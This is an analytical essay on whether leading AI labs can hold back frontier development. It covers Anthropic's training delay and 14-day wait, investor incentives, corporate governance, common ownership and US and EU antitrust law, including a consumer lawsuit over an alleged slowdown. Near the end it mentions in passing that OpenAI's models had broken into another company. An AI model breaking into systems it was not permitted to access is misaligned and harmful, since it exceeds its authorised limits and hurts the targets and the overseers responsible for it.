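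The labs made some explicit commitments on September 29, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" two weeks earlier. In December, Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord therefore includes two of the rich companies outside the leading group. But these commitments don't limit how fast a lab can train its models.

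### Anthropic's delay and what it buys

On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, is now scheduled to begin in January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei, the company's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

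He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But according to the AI Futures Project's model, delaying the training run that long postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or between one and two hours per day of delay. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, and the run can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts.

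The 14-day wait would do more, though it sounds more modest, because it interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require would delay the automation of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, but Anthropic has promised only to try the 14-day wait.

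Slowing the whole field was only one purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal and better behaved, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. The AI Futures Project's estimates don't measure that benefit.

Both measures are unilateral, as Amodei presents them. They could also act as a signal to rivals, as BP's Wednesday price increases did, because six weeks and 14 days are specific enough to copy. It is too early to know whether any rival will. BP repeated its signal for months before the others reliably matched it, but Anthropic will have few chances to repeat a delay to a major training run.

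Amodei suggests that restraint might also spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A rival that copies it to attract staff would have the same reason to do so even if Anthropic never reacted. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works better for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason not to fall behind as well as a reason to be careful.

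### Was anything held below a legal line?

No lab has visibly kept a model below a legal tripwire. Labs delayed work in 2026 because of a break-in, a company's own danger threshold or a decision to improve security. They resumed once they had better safeguards, or plan to resume when they do.

Anthropic still comes closest to a release cap. It reserves its Mythos models for vetted partners and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Once the filters work, though, it could sell a better model without any change in the law or signal from a rival.

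Sales and releases hardly slowed in the meantime. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached the general public in July after the government's restrictions ended, followed by Fable 5.1 in September and then Astra. On the day OpenAI described its training pause, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Axios called building AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history, with roughly 40 percent of the stock market tied to it.

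The delays also look short beside the pace of progress, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped all development during them. METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lab that did stop all development would miss about 30 percent growth in six weeks, or about 9 percent in two.

Some restraint came from companies outside the leading group. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon both said publicly that they were comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. Both companies are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would share the profits if the leaders kept to a cap, which makes them less likely than an independent entrant to undermine it. But both still have teams working on frontier models, and because they are already behind, they give up little by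 making such statements.

### Too little, or only talk

Many people who welcome these steps also think they are far too small. Lifland considers the November essay a step in the right direction and values the 14-day wait partly as practice. But he believes making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

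Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy itself. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, which encourages its rivals to join both races. He considers the level of safety it is aiming for "woefully inadequate". He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

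Others doubt the motive. Siegler, who compared the situation in August to a caution flag in motor racing, listed the explanations cynics would give: the leaders were shutting out later competitors, cutting runaway spending before going public, or short of computing power. He also thought the labs might really be afraid of what they were seeing. A chip shortage doesn't fit OpenAI's conduct well, because the company restarted its largest run ten days after describing the hold and took on an extra 20 percent for monitoring. Cost-cutting is harder to rule out, because a pause can both save money and reduce risk.

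On the night Amodei's essay came out in September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the essay would prove to be either an election stunt or "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies already in the lead. OpenAI had already paused some training by then, and Anthropic delayed its next model eleven weeks later, so neither company fails Sacks's test outright. But a lab could have done either just for good publicity. Holding back for several months while a rival sold a stronger model would be much harder to explain as marketing.

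## Would investors tolerate restraint?

A lab that held back for months while a rival sold a stronger model would have to explain itself to its shareholders. But Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company Alphabet are incorporated, gives directors much more freedom than many people believe. It does not require them to make as much money as they can, a duty under which a tacit cap would invite a lawsuit.

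### What the law demands

Directors of a Delaware company have two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before making a decision, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than themselves. If a shareholder challenges a business decision, the court starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors were informed, honest and trying to serve the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court asks only whether the decision had some rational business purpose.

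A dispute over baseball shows how much restraint the rule can protect. By 1966, every major-league team except the Chicago Cubs played night games. The Cubs were a Delaware company, and their president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install floodlights. A shareholder sued, alleging that Wrigley refused because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried that night games would affect the neighbourhood. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court dismissed the case, partly because a declining neighbourhood might hurt the club in the long run. A lab's directors could similarly argue that a capability limit is justified because an accident or a harsh new law would cost more than the lost sales.

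Their legal position would be weaker if they said the limit benefited humanity at shareholders' expense. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had justified as a way to protect its community-minded culture. The judge held that a for-profit company with outside shareholders can't openly adopt a policy of not maximising its economic value for them.

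Delaware law can also push directors towards caution. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, the state's supreme court ruled in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) that a shareholder could sue the directors for failing to set up any board-level system to monitor food safety. Directors of a lab who ignored warnings about a dangerous model might face a similar claim. But the business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who knowingly have their company break the law, so it would not cover a cap that antitrust law forbids.

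Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which avoids the difficulty Craigslist had. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Under the Delaware statute, a balancing decision is lawful if the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't choose something no sensible person would approve. This permits a great deal of restraint but doesn't require any. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone harmed by a model has no claim under this rule. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

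### Who can overrule management

Shareholders who dislike a lawful decision can still try to replace the people who made it, but at Anthropic they would fail. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects and removes a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial interest in the business. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

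Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave. The trust would then take over, but he thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security, so shareholders' profits should not count. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release.

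Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are ordinary companies controlled by their founders. In May, three public pension officials whose funds hold over $1 trillion objected to SpaceX's reported listing plans. They called its governance the most favourable to management ever brought to American public markets at that scale (NYC Comptroller, 2026).

| Developer | What directors must consider | Who can replace the board |
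|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Profit, people affected and public benefit | The trust for a majority of seats, the founders for the rest |
| OpenAI | The same, but only the mission on safety and security | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Google (Alphabet) | The company and its shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | The company and its shareholders, under Texas law | Elon Musk, who has long held most of the votes |

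Outside shareholders couldn't impose or end a cap by vote at any of these four companies. Their influence comes mainly from what they will pay for shares and whether they will provide more money.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's final prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue, and that its directors' wider duties may reduce the value of the shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In the first version, filed on October 26, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to protect it against theft. It gave neither a date nor the model's name, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) notes, so this may or may not be the delay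 that Amodei announced in November.

The company was much less willing to slow down alone for the sake of pacing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as keeping to the position in Amodei's September essay, that everything in the pacing plan except outside evaluators needs the whole industry. On that reading, the company is offering its investors the same conditional restraint. Anthropic has since gone slightly further by announcing that it will try the 14-day wait on its own.

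Mowshowitz also says the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's description of models that already write much of the company's code and "increasingly perform our research". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment on November 2 added that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

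Anthropic could follow that plan for a while with a cap on what it sells, but a cap on what it uses internally would undermine the plan. Investors could reasonably complain that the company had told them it could not compete under an internal cap. But lawyers write a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong and to promise very little, so it is a poor guide to what managers would do in a crisis.

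A stock market listing also makes a secret cap riskier. A company that told shareholders it was competing at the frontier while deliberately holding back could face a securities fraud suit. If it disclosed the cap instead, the disclosure would help rivals check that it was keeping to the limit. Anthropic's rivals have already learned from its prospectus about a training delay and how much computing power it has ordered.

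### Commitments and losses

By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Rijo reports that it will pay this over about two decades. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

A fixed debt doesn't by itself make a lab more tempted to break a cap. The earlier lab made $10 billion a year under a cap, $18 billion when it broke the cap and $6 billion in a race. If it owed a fixed $3 billion a year, all three profits would fall by $3 billion, and the discount factor it needs to keep to the cap would stay at 0.67.

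Commitments to pay for computers matter when they take away the savings from restraint. Suppose $2 billion of the $10 billion came from renting fewer computers, because smaller models need less training. A lab that has already committed to pay for those computers would lose that saving, so it would earn only $8 billion under the cap, and the threshold would rise to 0.83. The lab could try to recover part of the money by renting out the spare computers or using them to serve more customers.

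For now, Anthropic is short of computing capacity. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. This spending and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations were the main reasons it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

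Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by its rising valuation, according to a Register article that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*. Mowshowitz estimates that the company had $131 billion on hand before its listing, which raised another $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic could easily afford a six-week delay, but a cap that stopped its sales from growing for years would strain its finances, because it has ordered computers for a much larger business.

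OpenAI is under more immediate pressure. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore has to keep raising money, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the contest for capital as a contest for chips, data centres and staff. Investors who can't dismiss OpenAI's managers can still refuse to fund the next round, and a lab that seemed to be falling behind would have the most reason to fear this. The danger of bankruptcy also lowers the lab's effective discount factor, because the lab may not survive to collect future profits.

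### The share price in November

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and on November 19 they opened 34 percent higher, according to EconoTimes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public-benefit duties. Any such discount was too small to prevent the rise, but banks often price new shares low, so a first-day jump is fairly normal.

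Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent at the open when Amodei announced the training delay on November 30, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The size of the rise suggests that investors were reacting to something other than the delay itself. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* mentions a possible valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, 7 percent is $140 billion, while six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate is about $8 billion, or 0.4 percent of the company's value. Even if the delay had eliminated six weeks of sales, the effect on the share price would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

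The price could have moved for other reasons. In the same essay, Amodei proposed laws that might help established labs against newcomers. Over the weekend, people in the industry had been spreading rumours, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that its AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have been expecting a delay since October. The shares had traded for only six days, too few to show how much their price normally moved.

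Stango's study of credit card issuers used a better method, because it compared several announcements and included rivals' shares. If investors thought that a delay would lead to profitable restraint across the industry, Anthropic's shares and its rivals' shares should both rise. If they thought Anthropic was simply falling behind, its shares should fall and its rivals' should rise. This would be hard to test today, since OpenAI has no listed shares and AI is only part of Alphabet's business. The opening price on November 30 shows at most that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

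### Investors who want more restraint

One public investor asked for a longer delay than Anthropic was offering. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged the company to postpone its listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. According to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官* (2026), Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion and warned that a catastrophic incident could lower the share price. Anthropic went ahead with the listing five weeks later.

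The city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic at the time, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. That gave Levine little influence, but it also meant the pension funds would lose little if caution lowered Anthropic's value. If an AI accident reduced the value of their other investments by 0.1 percent, they would lose $330 million, at least 33 times their stake in Anthropic. A lab's founders have most of their wealth in one company, so they bear much less of that wider loss.

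Investors with shares in several labs might also prefer restraint for a more selfish reason. According to the common-ownership hypothesis, companies compete less when the same investors own large stakes in several of them, because one company's gain is partly another's loss.

In the two-lab version of the earlier example, the rival of a lab that breaks the cap earns only $2 billion that year. An investor with equal stakes in both labs therefore gains nothing in the first year, since the total is $20 billion either way, and loses once the race begins. If a lab's managers gave its rival's profits a weight of λ relative to their own, the discount factor they would need to hold back would be

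δ ≥ (8 − 8λ)/(12 − 4λ).

This is 0.67 when λ is zero, 0.4 when λ is one half, and zero when they care equally about both labs.

The best-known evidence comes from airlines. A few fund managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, were among the largest shareholders of several big American carriers. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) compared changes in ownership with changes in ticket prices on the same routes. An earlier version estimated that common ownership made tickets about 3 to 7 percent more expensive on average. The paper also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to any particular route. Prices rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership most.

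Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). They found that the correlation between common ownership and prices came from the airlines' market shares, which the measure of common ownership combines with investors' stakes. Market shares and prices affect each other, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of ownership.

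Other critics ask how a fund manager with perhaps 7 percent of an airline would get it to raise fares on one route. Antón, Ederer and colleagues offer an answer in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), which found that executives' pay depended less on their own company's performance where its investors also owned shares in its competitors. These executives gain less from competing hard, so nobody has to order them to compete gently.

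Even if the hypothesis holds for prices, it may not hold for research. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) showed that overlapping ownership can increase research when companies learn enough from one another's discoveries, because investors then profit from each discovery at several firms. AI labs copy each other's methods quickly, so their common owners might want more research instead of less.

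### Suppliers that own part of their customers

The most important overlapping stakes in AI belong to companies that also sell computing power. According to the newsletter The State of AI, Google owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, and Amazon has invested billions in it. Nvidia has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI and agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

In the two-lab example, a 14 percent stake in Anthropic would lower Google's required discount factor from 0.67 to 0.60. That would make Google a little more willing to keep to a cap but would not change Anthropic's incentives, since Anthropic does not own part of Google. Google also could not easily use its stake to make Anthropic compete less. Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carry no votes except where the law requires them.

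Google can also monitor Anthropic through its cloud business, because Anthropic has committed to buying about $121.3 billion of Google's cloud services. Anthropic also reportedly pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power. These two rivals therefore know something about how many chips Anthropic uses, though their contracts may restrict who sees the information. Both companies also earn more when Anthropic trains larger models.

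Nvidia's profit from selling chips to the labs could easily outweigh any benefit it gets as an investor from softer competition between them. Suppose a chipmaker owns 5 percent of each lab in the example. A race cuts the labs' combined profits from $20 billion to $12 billion a year, which costs the chipmaker $400 million. If the race also leads the labs to buy $4 billion more of its chips each year, and half of that is profit, the chipmaker earns another $2 billion and would rather see both labs race.

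## Does antitrust law allow it?

In the United States, whether antitrust law allows a cap depends mainly on whether the labs have agreed to it. Rivals can usually hold back in response to what they see one another doing, but they usually can't promise one another to hold back, even if customers lose just as much either way.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A firm acting alone can't breach it, and neither can several firms that act alike only because each takes account of the others. Lawyers call this behavior conscious parallelism, and economists call it tacit collusion.

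The Supreme Court has said several times that tacit coordination is not in itself illegal. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), film distributors had all refused to give a suburban Baltimore cinema their newest films. Each had its own reasons to prefer the big downtown cinemas, and the Court held that parallel behaviour is not in itself an offence. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a cigarette maker that had started selling cheap generics accused a rival of selling at a loss to force prices back up, in effect punishing it for defecting. The Court ruled against the generic maker and called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful".

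*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made such cases harder to bring. Customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted one company's chief executive, who had said that moving into a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The Court dismissed the case because former monopolies had obvious reasons of their own to stay in their own territories. A complaint must now allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct that each firm might have chosen independently.

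In 1962, the legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic reason why antitrust law tolerates tacit coordination. A judge can order firms to stop meeting, but can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets a price. A capability cap would be even harder to remedy, since the judge might have to order a lab to train a larger model.

Conspirators rarely put their agreements in writing, so courts may infer an agreement from parallel conduct together with additional evidence, known as plus factors. These include contacts between the firms shortly before they all changed course, and conduct that would have hurt each firm if it had acted alone. Such conduct proves little by itself, because tacit collusion produces it too. For example, a petrol station that raises its price without any agreement still loses money unless the station opposite follows.

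In a 2015 case about guitar prices, *In re Musical Instruments*, the federal appeals court that covers California wrote that it is reasonable to infer an agreement when a move would be so dangerous for a firm acting alone that no sensible firm would make it without assurances. That could count against the labs, because the more a lab would lose by holding back alone, the harder it would be to persuade a court that several labs had each done so without a deal.

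Courts demand quite strong evidence of an explicit agreement. In *In re Text Messaging* (2015), an executive at one of four mobile phone companies had called their price increases "colusive" [sic] in an email. The appeals court still ruled for the companies, because the evidence was consistent with tacit collusion.

Firms may adopt practices that make tacit restraint easier, if each does so independently. The Federal Trade Commission issued an order against the four American makers of lead additives for petrol, which gave customers long notice of price increases and, in some cases, promised them the lowest price offered to anyone. An appeals court overturned the order in 1984 because the companies had adopted these practices separately and had legitimate reasons for them. By the same reasoning, a lab could probably let in outside evaluators and publish their findings, even if this reassured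 its rivals.

Inviting a rival to collude can be illegal even if the rival never responds. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which the FTC interprets to include such invitations. In 2004, the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on a public call how his company would end a price war if its only competitor cooperated. The FTC accused Valassis of inviting collusion, and the company settled in 2006. Most such cases end in settlements, so the courts have seldom tested the theory. But a lab's public offer to slow down if its rivals do the same looks uncomfortably similar to Valassis's proposal, particularly if it specifies how much and when.

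### Concerted practices in Europe

The European Union's rule covers more. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and expressly mentions limits on technical development. The Court of Justice has defined a concerted practice as coordination in which companies, without reaching an agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

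In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a single meeting among five Dutch mobile phone operators could be enough to count as illegal collusion. The court also presumes that companies that stay in the market use what they have learned from one another, unless they show otherwise. German carmakers also exchanged information, in their case about how far they would clean diesel exhausts.

Purely tacit collusion is lawful in Europe too. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), producers announced their prices publicly every quarter, and the prices moved together. The court held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. The European Commission has since become warier of public signals. In 2016 it persuaded fourteen container shipping companies to stop announcing planned price increases in a form that let them test one another's intentions, though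 it did not find that they had broken the law.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 101. A lab with revenue of $50 billion that coordinated with its rivals to avoid the AI Act's duties would risk a fine of up to $5 billion, more than three times the $1.5 billion maximum it would face for breaching those duties.

### Why safety may be no defence

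American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means the firms can't defend them by explaining their reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that one of these is an agreement to limit output. An agreed pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

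The per se rule has exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because sports teams can't produce a contest without agreeing on some rules. AI labs can't easily use that argument, since they already sell competing models without any agreement on pace. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also takes a more promising argument from the case, that judges sometimes decline to condemn a type of arrangement they have little experience with. No American court has yet ruled on a safety pause by AI labs.

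Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and an industry can't exempt itself by arguing that its work is too dangerous for competition.

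Felstead thinks AI might be different enough for a court to be more lenient. The possible harm is catastrophic, and much of it would fall on people who never bought the product. Someone threatened by an engineered epidemic can't avoid it by choosing a safer chatbot, the way a customer worried about a badly designed bridge can hire a better engineer. A pause would also look less like an ordinary cartel if it began only when a model failed an objective test and ended once the developer fixed the problem.

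One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to weighing safety against competition at all. The expert argued that *Professional Engineers* may forbid it, that the antitrust agencies lack the expertise, and that companies would soon ask the agencies to consider other social goals. The expert's reading of *Professional Engineers* seems the stronger one. But a court that believed a pause might prevent mass deaths would have a strong reason to distinguish it from the ban on competitive bidding in that case.

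The argument for leniency is much weaker for a cap just below a regulatory tripwire. A lab that pauses because its model has become good at designing pathogens can cite that danger as its reason. If five labs agreed to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations so that none would have to publish a safety framework, they could hardly cite safety, because they would be restricting output to avoid a safety law.

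### Four ways to pause

The legal risk of a pause depends on what the labs promise one another. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work, and developers resume once they meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses each separately.

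| Version | What a lab promises | Antitrust risk | Why it might hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing required by law | Nothing to its rivals | None from obeying the law | The state can inspect and punish |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing | Little | Public pressure, and the example of other labs |
| Mutual auditor | To pause when a shared auditor says so | Intermediate | The auditor tests every lab and notifies the rest |
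| Pausing agreement | To test, notify its rivals and pause | Considerable, perhaps illegal per se | Each lab has committed itself to the others |

In the auditor version, each lab signs a contract only with the auditor but promises to pause when another lab's model fails, so one lab's bad result restricts what the others produce. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and tests that leave no room for discretion would help the labs argue for the rule of reason. A court might still find that the labs had made one agreement through an intermediary, as American courts have sometimes found when competitors signed similar contracts with the same supplier or customer.

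OpenAI's charter may also raise an antitrust issue. In it, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that helping a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and the result might be an illegal agreement. The charter leaves the terms to case-by-case agreements, so the promise is too vague to test.

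### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged slowdown, in federal court in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services.

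Their complaint contains a single claim, under Section 1. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this restricts both output and quality. Steve Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they want triple damages and an injunction against the alleged agreement.

Price-fixing cases usually depend on secret meetings or leaked emails, but this one relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer, and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. They also cite Altman's statement two days later that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and allege that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July. Stan notes that the complaint cites no internal documents, confidential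 witnesses or minutes, and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) gives this theory some support. The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew that the others had received it. The distributors largely did as he asked, and the Court held that they had conspired, even without proof that they had discussed it with one another. A public essay also lets each rival know what the others have read.

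The plaintiffs also cite the labs' own account of their incentives. A July statement signed by executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, apparently the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If slowing down alone is against a lab's interest, a joint slowdown looks more like the result of an agreement.

The case has serious weaknesses, though. Film distributors changed their contracts after the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, but the labs kept releasing stronger models after the essay. None of the four leaders proposed a speed or a limit, and agreeing with someone's opinion is different from agreeing to act on it. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, but that step was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic had said it would do unilaterally. The companies can also argue that each became more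 cautious for its own reasons, since OpenAI's models had broken into another company two months earlier.

Amodei also addressed much of his essay to governments. American law protects companies that jointly ask for legislation, even if they hope it will hurt their competitors. The plaintiffs seem aware of this. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

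Damages would also be hard to calculate. The plaintiffs argue that customers pay partly for steady improvements, so slower improvement at the same price amounts to a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They don't allege that subscription prices rose, and they concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected the products on sale. To prove a loss, they would need to show how good the models would have been without the agreement, which even evaluators working inside a lab could estimate only roughly.

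A small loss per customer could still add up. Suppose 30 million people pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service 5 percent less valuable. Together they would lose $360 million a year, and triple damages would come to about $1.1 billion. A court can make any one conspirator pay the full amount.

Subscribers' claims can also fail before anyone calculates damages. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. That case concerned a contract between a supplier and its customer, so it is little help in judging whether the labs agreed to slow down.

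By October 3, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The court had not certified a class, which it must do before the four plaintiffs can represent other subscribers. It set the first case conference for December 23.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In his essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. Stan calls this exchange central to the lawsuit, because the plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew about the legal risk and Altman's reply shows they went ahead anyway.

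Both executives could be right, because they were discussing different things. A lab needs no waiver to admit evaluators or delay its own training, but it may well need one to negotiate a common pace with other labs. Asking for a waiver is weak evidence that the proposed talks would be illegal, since a careful lawyer would recommend asking either way.

The antitrust authorities have been unsympathetic. In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions to agree on development limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies wanted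 a broad exemption from Congress and federal regulators that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay describes a much narrower waiver, for conversations.

Hanley and Rao (2026), who work on competition policy at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, reached a similar conclusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They don't reject safety talks altogether, and propose an interim way to structure them.

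The charge of regulatory capture is broader, because it covers the labs' requests for regulation as well as for an exemption. Stigler wrote the best-known version of this argument in 1971, when he proposed that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. *The Federal AI Moat*, a polemical article in the newsletter Dossier, applies the argument to Anthropic. It calls regulation a "fence" that governments can sell to incumbents, and predicts that the experts on any supervisory body would come from the companies they supervise or from institutions those companies fund.

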